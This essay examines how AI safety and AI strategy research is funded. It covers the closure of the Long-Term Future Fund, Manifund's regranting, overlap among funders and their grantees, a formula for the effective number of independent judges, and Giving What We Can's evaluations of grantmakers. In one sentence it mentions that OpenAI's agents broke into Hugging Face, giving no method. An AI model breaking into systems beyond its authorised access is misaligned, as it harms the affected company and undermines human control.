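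The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in nine years. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining balance for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund with a new full-time team. EA Funds lists AI governance and technical safety as the new fund's two main areas. The fund makes small grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, according to Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*.

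Twenty-two Manifund regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by the middle of 2026. The grants totaled $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each. The program funded very little strategy work at first. In 2023, Manifund sent $1.57 million to technical AI safety and $112,000 to AI governance. Judging by project titles, strategy and governance work received about $408,000 of the $2 million that Manifund lists for the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026. Nearly 90% of that $408,000 went to Forethought.

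Funding could soon grow far larger. Anthropic listed its shares in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and that the company plans to put 5% of its stock, about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI lists as well. That projection covers every cause, and global health and animal welfare charities also hope to receive some of the money. If 1% went to AI strategy research, the field would receive $400 million a year.

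### Five tests of independence

Funders can share people, information, criteria, a source of money, or a reluctance to criticise one another in public. The table summarises the public record on each of these for the funders other than Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | Money | Staff and advisers | Information and referrals | Criteria | Published disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Separate: Tallinn | Some recommenders run grantees | Recommenders talk freely; one publishes notes for other donors | Its own, with guidance from Tallinn | Asterisks on 2 of 88 recommendations in 2025 |
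| Manifund | Mixed: an anonymous donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, others | Regrantors work at grantees, AI companies and Longview | Larger funders read its public reasons | Each regrantor's own | Rare; most reasons are favourable |
| Longview | Mixed: various donors; the Survival and Flourishing Fund helps pay its costs | One grantmaker also received a Manifund budget | Gives regrantors its opinion of applicants | Prefers larger grants | Unclear |
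| Transformative AI Fund | Seed money from the Long-Term Future Fund | New team, with the old fund's head as adviser | May receive the old fund's applications | New projects, open to anyone | Too new; plans quarterly reports |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared: Tallinn, Moskovitz, the ARM Fund, others | Evaluators from the two older funds | One pool of applications | Each donor picks evaluators | Too new |

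The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the funder most clearly separate from Coefficient Giving, because it has its own donor and its own way of deciding. Lightcone Commons brings the two funders' donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, together. They can still follow different evaluators there, but if they follow the same one, a project they both fund has passed only one person's judgement.

### Where the money comes from

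A fund with its own managers can quickly come to depend on larger funders. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported two large grants to the fund at the end of 2021: $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together these were nearly twice what the Long-Term Future Fund had paid out in the second half of that year. Bergal guessed that small donors could no longer cover its grants and that it would rely mainly on larger funders. If a researcher had money from all three in 2022, her sources overlapped, because the first two were helping to pay for the third. Her work was still judged separately by the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers chose its grants themselves.

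The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported several of the other funders. In 2024 it recommended $530,000 for the ARM Fund, $522,000 for Longview and $90,000 for Manifund. An earlier grant from it funded most of Manifund's 11 small regrantors in 2023, who had about $50,000 each. An anonymous donor chose and funded the five large regrantors, who had up to about $400,000 each.

Donors with no connection to each other could still lose their money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of AI companies do. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether the loss would matter,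 since money for AI safety might be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true of work on fast AI progress, but a think tank with five funders and a two-year plan would still have to lay off its staff.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle so that any profit would go to philanthropy. Tuna said they also wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They no longer stand to gain privately, but their giving can still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. This is a particular problem for strategy research, which may conclude that governments should slow AI companies down. Anthropic's employees will face a stronger conflict as donors, because strict limits on the company could lower the price of their own shares. There is no public sign that such conflicts have affected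 a grant. Stan raises a similar worry about Redwood Research, a technical safety group that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and future money for such work depends on the value of the companies under investigation.

### The same people in several places

Four people wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from late 2021, and each helped decide grants for at least two of the funders in this field. Asya Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, Evan Hubinger and Adam Gleave became two of Manifund's five large regrantors in 2023, and Habryka later started Lightcone Commons.

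EA Funds and Open Philanthropy tried to separate in 2023. Caleb Parikh, who ran the Long-Term Future Fund after Bergal, announced the change in *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023). Open Philanthropy's employees gave up leadership positions at EA Funds, and Bergal stepped down as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund the same year. But Open Philanthropy still supplied most of the money for the sister EA Infrastructure Fund. The announcement said it would match other people's donations, and at that fund it added two dollars to every matched dollar, which came to about $2 million of the $3.2 million the fund received over the following months.

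That is probably better than the reverse, because matching lets small donors decide how much a fund gets and leaves the managers free to choose grants, whereas a chair who works for the largest funder can bring that funder's opinions into every decision. Bergal seems to have been aware of this danger, since she warned readers in the 2021 report not to take a grant or a rejection from the Long-Term Future Fund as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do.

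Manifund recruits regrantors who work in the field and usually avoids professional grantmakers. The first ten it announced for 2025 included people from Google DeepMind, the AI testing groups METR and Apollo Research, and the AI Futures Project. Several had received Manifund grants. One of the ten, Aidan O'Gara, was already making grants at Longview. Manifund invited him anyway because a personal budget would let him make small grants quickly, including some that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. His name and those of two others from the first ten do not appear among the 146 grants of the following cycle.

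These regrantors know their field because they compete, collaborate and socialise in it. Two of them, Thomas Larsen and, later, Lauren Mangla, worked at the AI Futures Project, which received $15,000 from Manifund in May 2025. Three other regrantors gave the money, so neither Larsen nor Mangla funded their own employer. But a regrantor at one strategy group who considers a grant to another is in much the same position as the chip analyst who reviews a rival's proposal.

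The Survival and Flourishing Fund also asks leaders of organisations it funds to evaluate applications. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025. Their track contributed only $46,000 of the $1.6 million awarded to the institute, so if they tried to favour their employer, they did not succeed, but they still helped decide how much its competitors received.

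The new donors at Anthropic have close personal ties to Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism, the movement Coefficient Giving grew out of, will have an outsized influence on where the employees' money goes. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. If Anthropic's employees ask Coefficient Giving's staff whom to support, they will add a great deal of money to the field but little independent judgement.

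### Shared applications and second-hand opinions

Almost all applications to the Long-Term Future Fund whose applicants agreed to sharing went to Lightcone Commons. EA Funds may also pass applications to the Transformative AI Fund, including some that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers have rejected. Sharing saves applicants from filling in the same form three times. It also lets another funder consider a rejected project, which could make the funders more independent if they shared only the application. If the first fund's managers add their opinion, the next fund may repeat their mistake.

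A small grant from 2021 shows how one opinion can look like several. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $44,552 to support people learning to work on AI alignment infrastructure, one of whom already had Open Philanthropy funding. The EA Infrastructure Fund had referred the project, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid largely on its recommendation. On a public list of grants, the Long-Term Future Fund would appear to agree with Open Philanthropy, although it had mostly deferred to the EA Infrastructure Fund. In the same round, Habryka recommended $70,000 for David Manheim's work on policy and biological risk. He had not looked at it in great depth because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would have been happy to pay Manheim if it could.

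Published opinions reach more donors. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) drew on two rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to advise other donors on where to give, and warned them that he'd had little time to investigate. He has now taken part in four of the fund's rounds and has agreed to evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. A donor who reads his list, follows him on Lightcone Commons and sees that the Survival and Flourishing Fund likes the same group may be getting one person's opinion three times.

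Small funders also pass information to large ones. An Open Philanthropy employee learned from a post by Manifund's Austin Chen that Arb, a research firm, was raising money for an overview of AI safety in 2024, and Open Philanthropy then planned to give $5,000. Manifund knew the project well because Gavin Leech, one of its regrantors, works at Arb. This kind of sharing does little harm to independence because it only tells the larger funder that a project exists, and that funder can still judge the proposal for itself.

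Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors direct through them. In a $20 million round, that is up to $400,000, which could attract people who would otherwise be too busy. But evaluators earn more if more donors follow them, so they have a reason to recommend what donors already like. The platform waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution because Habryka was involved with both. A reader of the announcement replied that bias in where the money goes matters more than fees, because many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the evaluators. The reader considered this inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if people recognised it.

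### Criteria and open disagreement

The funders' procedures differ more than their beliefs. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers publish lists of projects they want someone to start, while the Transformative AI Fund waits for applications because it hopes to find projects that "nobody thought to ask for". The Survival and Flourishing Fund favours applicants that excite one recommender. Yet nearly all of them believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, expect most grants to achieve little, and put great weight on the person they are funding. Manifund tells its regrantors to "fund people, not projects", much like Open Philanthropy's early preference for competent people who shared its values. If that belief about people is wrong, the differences in procedure will not reveal it.

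The clearest exception is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track, which focuses on people who have little power. In 2025 it was the only track to recommend money for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University, and it recommended $318,000 for GovAI, for which the Main Track recommended nothing. The Fairness Track controlled only about 5% of the round. A funder could learn more from a small track like this than from a second Main Track, even if the funder disagrees with most of its choices.

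Open disagreement is rare. Recommenders put asterisks beside two of the 88 recommendations in 2025, for Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology, neither of which works mainly on AI strategy. Manifund has said that Open Philanthropy sometimes lacks information or is "just wrong about the value of a proposal", but it gave no example. Private disagreement may be much more common. Funders who meet at the same conferences and share applicants have good reasons to be polite, and public criticism could hurt a grantee that had no part in the dispute.

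### How many strategy groups the funders share

The next table covers nine well-known organisations that do strategy research or closely related work. It counts grants from Coefficient Giving, recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025, and grants by Manifund regrantors. An organisation with a dash may still have received a grant in another year or through another charity.

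| Organisation | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | $15.3 million | $755,000 | – |
| GovAI | $4.4 million since late 2024 | $756,000 | – |
| Safe AI Forum | $1.2 million | $580,000 | – |
| AI Futures Project | – | $2.5 million | $15,000 |
| Forethought | – | $103,000 | $365,000 |
| SaferAI | – | $406,000 | $100,000 |
| CSET | $101.9 million | – | – |
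| Epoch AI | $68 million | – | – |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | – | $1.6 million | – |

At least six of the nine grantees have received money from two of these three funders. One of the two is always the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and no grantee in these records has support from all three. Manifund's regrantors and Coefficient Giving therefore share fewer grantees than their social ties might suggest, at least in strategy work.

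Coefficient Giving has provided about 95% of the money IAPS received from these sources, so counting funders makes the overlap look more balanced than it is. Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the results, and dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of funders. For IAPS it is 1 / (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 1.1. IAPS would hardly need to change its plans if the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew, but several more funders of that size could not replace Coefficient Giving.

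The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to reduce such dependence with matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give. $696,000 of its $756,000 for GovAI was a matching pledge. The pledge encourages GovAI to find new donors, but it also makes Tallinn's giving depend on other people's decisions. Outsiders who later see new names on GovAI's donor list should remember that the pledge gave those donors an extra reason to give.

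Funders may share grantees because the grantees are good. If IAPS writes careful reports, two competent funders should both notice. Funders may also make the same mistake, such as trusting the same adviser or overrating applicants who talk about risk the way they do. In the earlier example of follow-on funding, a project with one funder's support had a 56% chance of being good. That chance rises to 79% if a second, equally skilled funder independently agrees, but stays at 56% if the second funder copies the first. An outsider can't tell from the list of funders on a website whether they decided independently.

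### What thirteen regrantors are worth

Manifund had 13 regrantors in 2025. If they all liked a project, the value of that agreement would depend on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* judges each estimate a project's value, with an error variance of 1, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *c*. The average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*. For *m* judges with unrelated errors it would be 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

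*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

Thirteen judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 13/7, or about 1.9, independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 3.8. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*c*, which is 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5 at 0.2. All 22 of Manifund's regrantors would also be equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges at a correlation of 0.5. The five who backed Forethought would be equivalent to 1.7 at that correlation, or 2.8 at 0.2.

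Nobody knows how strongly funders' errors are correlated. To estimate this, several funders would have to score the same proposals before talking to one another, and someone would then have to find out how valuable each proposal actually was. Without that last step, similar scores could reflect either a shared insight or a shared blind spot. The initial curves of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders would be good data to start with.

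The formula applies to averaged opinions, but each regrantor decides alone what to fund. The 13 regrantors may therefore be much more useful than 1.9 for finding neglected projects, provided they look in different places. A regrantor in Sydney and one in Washington could make the same errors about AI policy and still find different applicants.

### What part-time regrantors might see

Manifund's central argument for regranting is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know a few excellent projects from their own work and the professional has run out of obvious ones. Anyone's view of the field depends on where they live, whom they know and what they understand. A foundation that wants a wider view has to hire and train staff, while Manifund can give another researcher a budget and increase it if the first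 grants go well. With $5 million, Manifund would like to fund 15 proven regrantors and 20 new ones.

Its best example is a small grant. In 2023 Joel Becker met Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who wanted a desk and access to AI models for a few experiments but was not sure whether to ask for them. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million, some of it from Longview. A professional grantmaker who waits for applications would have missed Long, and would also miss many strategy researchers who could write a useful paper between jobs. But the example comes from Manifund's list of successes, so it illustrates how the method can work without showing how often it does.

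Parikh makes a related argument about the Long-Term Future Fund, which relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with research and organisations to form deep views of their own, and so find it hard to back promising ideas that have low status. EA Funds has nevertheless replaced his part-time team with a full-time one. It cites the improvement in its animal welfare fund after a full-time head was hired, and it hopes to answer applicants faster. Both could be right, since a full-time manager is better at replying within a fortnight, while a working researcher may be better at recognising an unusual idea. Parikh will advise the new fund, which may help it keep some of the old fund's knowledge and habits.

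Part-time regrantors have other jobs, and in 2023 the large regrantors were so busy that much of their money was unspent a couple of weeks before the end of the year. Several then rushed to make grants, and the budget ran out, so Manifund had to reject two recommendations it would normally have approved. Manifund thought the same money could have gone to better projects, or reached them sooner, if the regrantors had acted earlier. The small regrantors were more active, although most had less experience and far less to spend.

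The argument that regrantors have special knowledge is weakest for Manifund's largest strategy grant, the $200,000 that Neel Nanda gave to Forethought. Forethought was already well known, and Nanda had asked two professional funders about it before giving. Manifund also advises regrantors that Open Philanthropy should already know about an organisation that has raised more than $1 million. The argument fits Manifund's small strategy grants much better. In the latest cycle, these included $12,000 for an exchange on AI governance with a focus on China and $5,000 for a project on precautionary governance. Longview would hardly ever consider grants this small.

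A grant made after another funder refused would be good evidence of independent judgement. Public lists do not record refusals, but some regrantors' comments hint at them. Mangla gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000 partly because it "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects", and Larsen wrote that many of the usual sources could not fund it. Neither named a funder that had refused or gave a reason. Manifund has said that Open Philanthropy sometimes avoids good opportunities because of the risk to its reputation. If that happened here, the regrantors usefully took a risk that a larger funder would not, but they may not have disagreed with it about the quality of Lightcone's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported Lightcone, recommending $1.3 million for it in 2025.

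A funder that refused after others had agreed is even harder to find. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only $103,000 for Forethought in 2025, about a twentieth of what it recommended for the AI Futures Project, although both groups study how advanced AI will affect the world. Its recommenders may have been less impressed by Forethought than the Manifund regrantors were a few months later. They may just as easily have expected another funder to pay.

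## Outside evaluation of the funders

Public lists of grants cannot show how carefully a funder made its decisions. An outsider would have to read the funder's files. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income to charity and advises them where to give it, did this in 2023 for two funds that support work on AI. They were the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview runs for donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks. According to Giving What We Can, nobody had independently evaluated the work of such evaluators before.

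### Why these two funds

Giving What We Can relies on other organisations to investigate individual charities, so their mistakes become mistakes in its own advice. It was also about to launch a Risks and Resilience Fund and had to choose who would spend the money. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* explains that Giving What We Can gave priority to evaluators its donors already supported. It also asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluator they would consider relying on after a favourable review. Six named Longview (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*).

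This choice left out most of the money for AI strategy research. Townsend lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund as other funders in the area. He understood that ordinary donors could give only through Manifund, which he considered a platform rather than an expert evaluator. The choice made sense for serving small donors, but it left the largest funder unreviewed. Giving What We Can used a referral from Open Philanthropy as one of four pieces of evidence for recommending an animal charity that year, while acknowledging that it had not evaluated Open Philanthropy.

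### Ten days and part of the files

Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, or one working week for two people. Planning, internal discussion and correspondence took up much of that. If the two researchers had spent all of that time reading LTFF files, they would have had about 18 minutes for each of the 263 grants the fund made in the year to March 2023.

Longview showed the researchers its internal grantmaking guide, its applicant questionnaires and an annotated list of its advisers. They saw nearly the full case for several of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants. For the rest, they saw what Longview had told its donors, which generally left out some of the arguments it had considered. They also had partial or full access to the reasoning behind six other grants or investigations. Longview had redacted sensitive details in some of these files, including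 some that were important to the decision. The researchers saw only one proposal that Longview had examined thoroughly and then not funded, so they learned little about how it rejects proposals.

Neither Townsend nor his colleague Sjir Hoeijmakers had deep knowledge of the field, though both had some experience of making or evaluating this type of grant. They asked three people to comment on a draft, two from Founders Pledge and one from Effective Giving. Both organisations also advise donors, so the three knew the work but were not far removed from the funders being evaluated. Townsend wished he had consulted experts early enough to change what the evaluation covered.

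The review also had a serious conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written the text for its launch and its grant reports. Both organisations were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Partway through the review, Giving What We Can handed its role in the fund to Longview. That reduced the conflict in future, but Townsend was still judging a fund his employer had created and already recommended. He disclosed this near the top of his report. He also criticised his employer for leaving possible harms and the case against a grant out of the fund's public reports, when Longview's internal files nearly always included one or the other.

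The LTFF review had similar limits, including conflicts of interest, incomplete access and little outside expertise.

### What the reviews found

Longview's process made a good impression. Longview starts with a long list of candidates, many suggested by its advisers, and narrows it down. The investigator then sets out how the grant is supposed to help, what would happen without the money, who else might pay, and the reasons Longview might refuse. Longview roughly ranks the remaining proposals and funds the best ones, unless it would rather save the money or pass a proposal to another funder.

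At least one file barely discussed how large the grant should be, and some contained much less reasoning than others, mostly those for smaller grants. Longview also had no fixed measure of a grant's benefit and no defined threshold for funding. It argued that it makes few enough grants to compare them directly, and that maintaining a threshold would take time away from finding better grants. Townsend found this persuasive, although the LTFF and several other evaluators did use a threshold.

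Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. This could lead it to overestimate its own accuracy. Suppose it renews half its grants, and forecasts of success come true for 80% of those and 30% of the others. Longview would see a success rate of 80% when the true rate was 55%. It could avoid this by checking every forecast on its due date, which would take little time for a funder with so few grants.

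The LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic method of choosing among them, but more room for improvement. Giving What We Can wanted the fund to record more, better and more varied reasoning, and to answer applicants faster. It blamed most of these problems on the surge in applications. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* supports the complaint about speed, since the mean response time over the fund's whole history was 54 days. The thin records also made the review less useful, because a reviewer who finds two sentences in a file cannot tell whether the manager thought carefully or barely thought at all.

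The table shows how the two funds differed in 2023.

| | LTFF | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grantee | Individuals and small new projects | Larger organisations |
| Share of grants related to AI | Higher | Lower |
| Time for each grant | Little, because there were many | More, because there were few |
| Chance that others would have paid | Lower | Higher |
| Rule for funding | A threshold | A rough ranking |
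| Room to improve the process | More | Less |
| Share of the Risks and Resilience Fund | Half | Half |

Giving What We Can had a higher opinion of Longview's process but found no justifiable reason to think that an extra dollar would do more good at one fund than at the other. It recommended both and split its own fund equally between them. Townsend noted that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant is good or bad. A fund could follow an excellent process and still support projects that half of the experts think are harmful.

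An equal split between the two funds is a reasonable response to not knowing which was better, but it does not mean they were equally good. The split may not have been equal in practice either. Longview said openly that other donors would have paid for many of its fund's grants anyway. A gift to the fund could therefore free one of Longview's wealthy clients to support something else, so Townsend also looked at Longview's other grants.

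Both recommendations also depended on what else was available. In *AMA* (Hoeijmakers, Alana HF and Townsend, 2023), a public question-and-answer session, Townsend said that Giving What We Can might recommend the only evaluator in a field even if its work was not particularly impressive, as long as donors had no better option. He also said that only two people worked directly on deciding the recommendations. A donor who gave through the Risks and Resilience Fund could therefore still depend heavily on one or two people's judgement, this time about which grantmakers to trust.

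### Auditing a process and verifying a judgement

A reviewer can audit a funder's process by checking whether the funder took steps that usually lead to good decisions, such as asking qualified people, writing down the case against the grant and comparing it with the alternatives. To verify a judgement, the reviewer has to test a claim the grant depends on, using evidence or expertise that did not come from the funder.

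One of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants shows the difference. Another funder had referred a technical project to Longview and discussed the case with it. Longview also consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend thought among the most qualified people for the job. It collected references, planned a follow-up, and made some of the money conditional on the first year's results. Townsend and his colleague looked for gaps and bad inferences in the case and found none. But they did not know the subject, so they had to defer to Longview and its advisers "for most of the key premises".

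An auditor could confirm that a conclusion followed from its premises without knowing whether the premises were true. For a study of chip tracking, for example, the file might contain the claim that smugglers cannot fake a chip's location and a note that two respected engineers agreed. The auditor could check the engineers' credentials and the logic of the argument. To find out whether smugglers can fake the location, the auditor would need a third engineer who had not seen the file's conclusion.

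A clean audit is weaker evidence when reviewers cannot test the premises behind the grants. Suppose a fifth of a funder's grants rest on a serious mistake, and reviewers read six files. If they recognise every mistake they see, they have a 74% chance of finding at least one. If they lack technical knowledge and recognise only a quarter of the mistakes, the chance falls to 26%, and the funder would receive a clean report about three times in four.

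Townsend came closer to verification with an older Longview grant. He knew the grantee, and Longview had forecast several of its key figures. Longview's two follow-up documents had not systematically compared the forecasts with the results, so Townsend did it himself from public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded the forecasts. This tested part of Longview's judgement, but on only one grant, and the forecasts concerned the grantee's performance, not how much it had reduced any risk. The file also contained nothing negative about the people receiving the money, which Townsend thought suggested some lack of balance.

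Verification is easier when an evaluator publishes numbers. In 2025 Giving What We Can reviewed the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing. The reviewers applied assumptions from the institute's recent study of a malnutrition charity to its older study of a malaria charity. This substantially raised the malaria charity's estimated value, to about the level of the institute's top recommendations. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* gives this as one of three reasons for not yet relying on the institute, a decision it calls unusually difficult. The new estimate was very uncertain, but the exercise tested one of the institute's conclusions as well as the steps that led to it.

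Nobody could do the same to a strategy funder that never estimates the value of its grants. This gives evaluators an incentive to publish less, because publishing more gives reviewers more to criticise. In its reply to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), Animal Charity Evaluators suggested that its detailed public reviews may have put it at a disadvantage. After Giving What We Can declined to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund, Founders Pledge's research director replied that he doubted anyone could meet the standard except GiveWell, which estimates how much good global health charities do per dollar. Founders Pledge makes many urgent grants of $50,000 to $200,000, and he argued that reducing uncertainty about each one would leave less time to find others.

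The LTFF could have used the same defence, but it had no competitor like GiveWell. A donor who sees a global health fund and a catastrophic-risk fund on the same list of recommendations may not realise that the second has no such competitor. *Review of past grants*, a critique of a $100,000 grant for a video game, claimed that donors expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure begged readers not to expect that from anyone funding work on the long-term future, because "such analysis does not exist". He added that most software startups produce nothing either, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent engineer's time.

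### What happened after 2023

The reviews were meant to be the first of a series, so a fund that failed to improve would risk losing its recommendation. Animal Charity Evaluators' grant program is the clearest known case of a review changing how a grantmaker works and then moving money towards it. Giving What We Can did not recommend the program in 2023, and Animal Charity Evaluators says it made several changes after reflecting on the criticism. Giving What We Can (2024) found that the program had substantially improved how it chose grants and set their size, and decided to give it half of Giving What We Can's animal welfare fund.

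Nothing comparable happened to the two catastrophic-risk funds. Giving What We Can's 2024 reviews covered animal welfare and global health. It had hoped to review Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund that year but reviewed Founders Pledge's global health fund instead. In 2025, Giving What We Can doubled the time for each review to about 20 researcher-days and completed only two, of GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute. Giving What We Can (2025) listed new reviews of the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund among its next priorities because it had last examined them in 2023.

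The LTFF closed before Giving What We Can could publish a second review, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it in August 2026. Giving What We Can accepts donations for the new fund but does not recommend it, because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. It was somewhat encouraged that the LTFF managers decided to give the new fund about $1 million that they could have used to make grants themselves. Those managers may well know whether their successors are competent, but EA Funds runs both funds, so their decision is not an outside evaluation.

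Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund once it has grants to review, most likely in early 2027. The fund's first grants will be a few months old by then, so many of the projects will still be under way, but reviewers will be able to see how quickly the fund answers applicants and how well it records its reasons. To check some of its judgements as well, they could send a few proposals to outside specialists without revealing which ones the fund had accepted.

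A long gap between reviews weakens the threat of losing a recommendation. The LTFF kept benefiting from its 2023 result for almost three years, while its staff, applicants and AI all changed.

### Reviews of the grantees and their research

Other outsiders have evaluated the organisations that receive the money. In 2021 Nuño Sempere published a set of shallow evaluations of organisations concerned with the long-term future, including CSET. He tried to identify the questions one would have to answer to estimate each organisation's impact in numbers. He answered some of them, but did not reach estimates that would let a donor rank the organisations. The evaluations were partly a test of whether newcomers could learn from public ratings about weak organisations whose faults only insiders knew.

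Sempere did this work at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small non-profit led by Ozzie Gooen, an LTFF grantee. He published the evaluations on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many grantmakers and grantees could read them. No funder appears to have said publicly that it changed a grant because of them or because of his review of the LTFF's old grants, published the same month.

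Mowshowitz writes his yearly guide to non-profits for a more obvious audience, people deciding where to donate at the end of the year. His subscribers support his writing, and much of the guide's information comes from his work as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The guide includes Balsa Research, which he runs, and he discloses this. It describes organisations that he thinks donors should consider, so readers cannot tell whether he disliked an absent one or never looked at it. The guide probably influences some private donations, but there is no public example of an institutional funder reversing a decision because of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already heard his opinions.

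The Unjournal pays experts to assess individual pieces of research that are already public, mostly in economics and other quantitative social science, and publishes their reports and ratings. Researchers can reply, and readers deciding whether to rely on a study can see what the experts doubted. The Unjournal's money comes from grants, including some from the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so funders in the field indirectly pay for the criticism. However, The Unjournal chooses the reviewers, and the reviewers have no say in who receives a grant.

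Giving What We Can, which directs donations, counted a favourable Unjournal review of the Happier Lives Institute's study of psychotherapy charities among the institute's strengths in 2025. It still decided not to rely on the institute's recommendations, because it was worried about low attendance at one of the recommended charities and about results there that looked much weaker than the wider research predicted. Giving What We Can had to decide whether the institute's whole process reliably finds the best charities, and the Unjournal review covered only one study.

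Some AI strategy research would suit The Unjournal's method. For example, an economist could judge whether the uncertain estimates in Forethought's paper on explosive AI progress can support its conclusion. A funder could commission the review before renewing a grant and agree to publish it whatever the result. The method would not work for the confidential advice that some strategy groups also give ministers, because the reviewer would have nothing public to assess.
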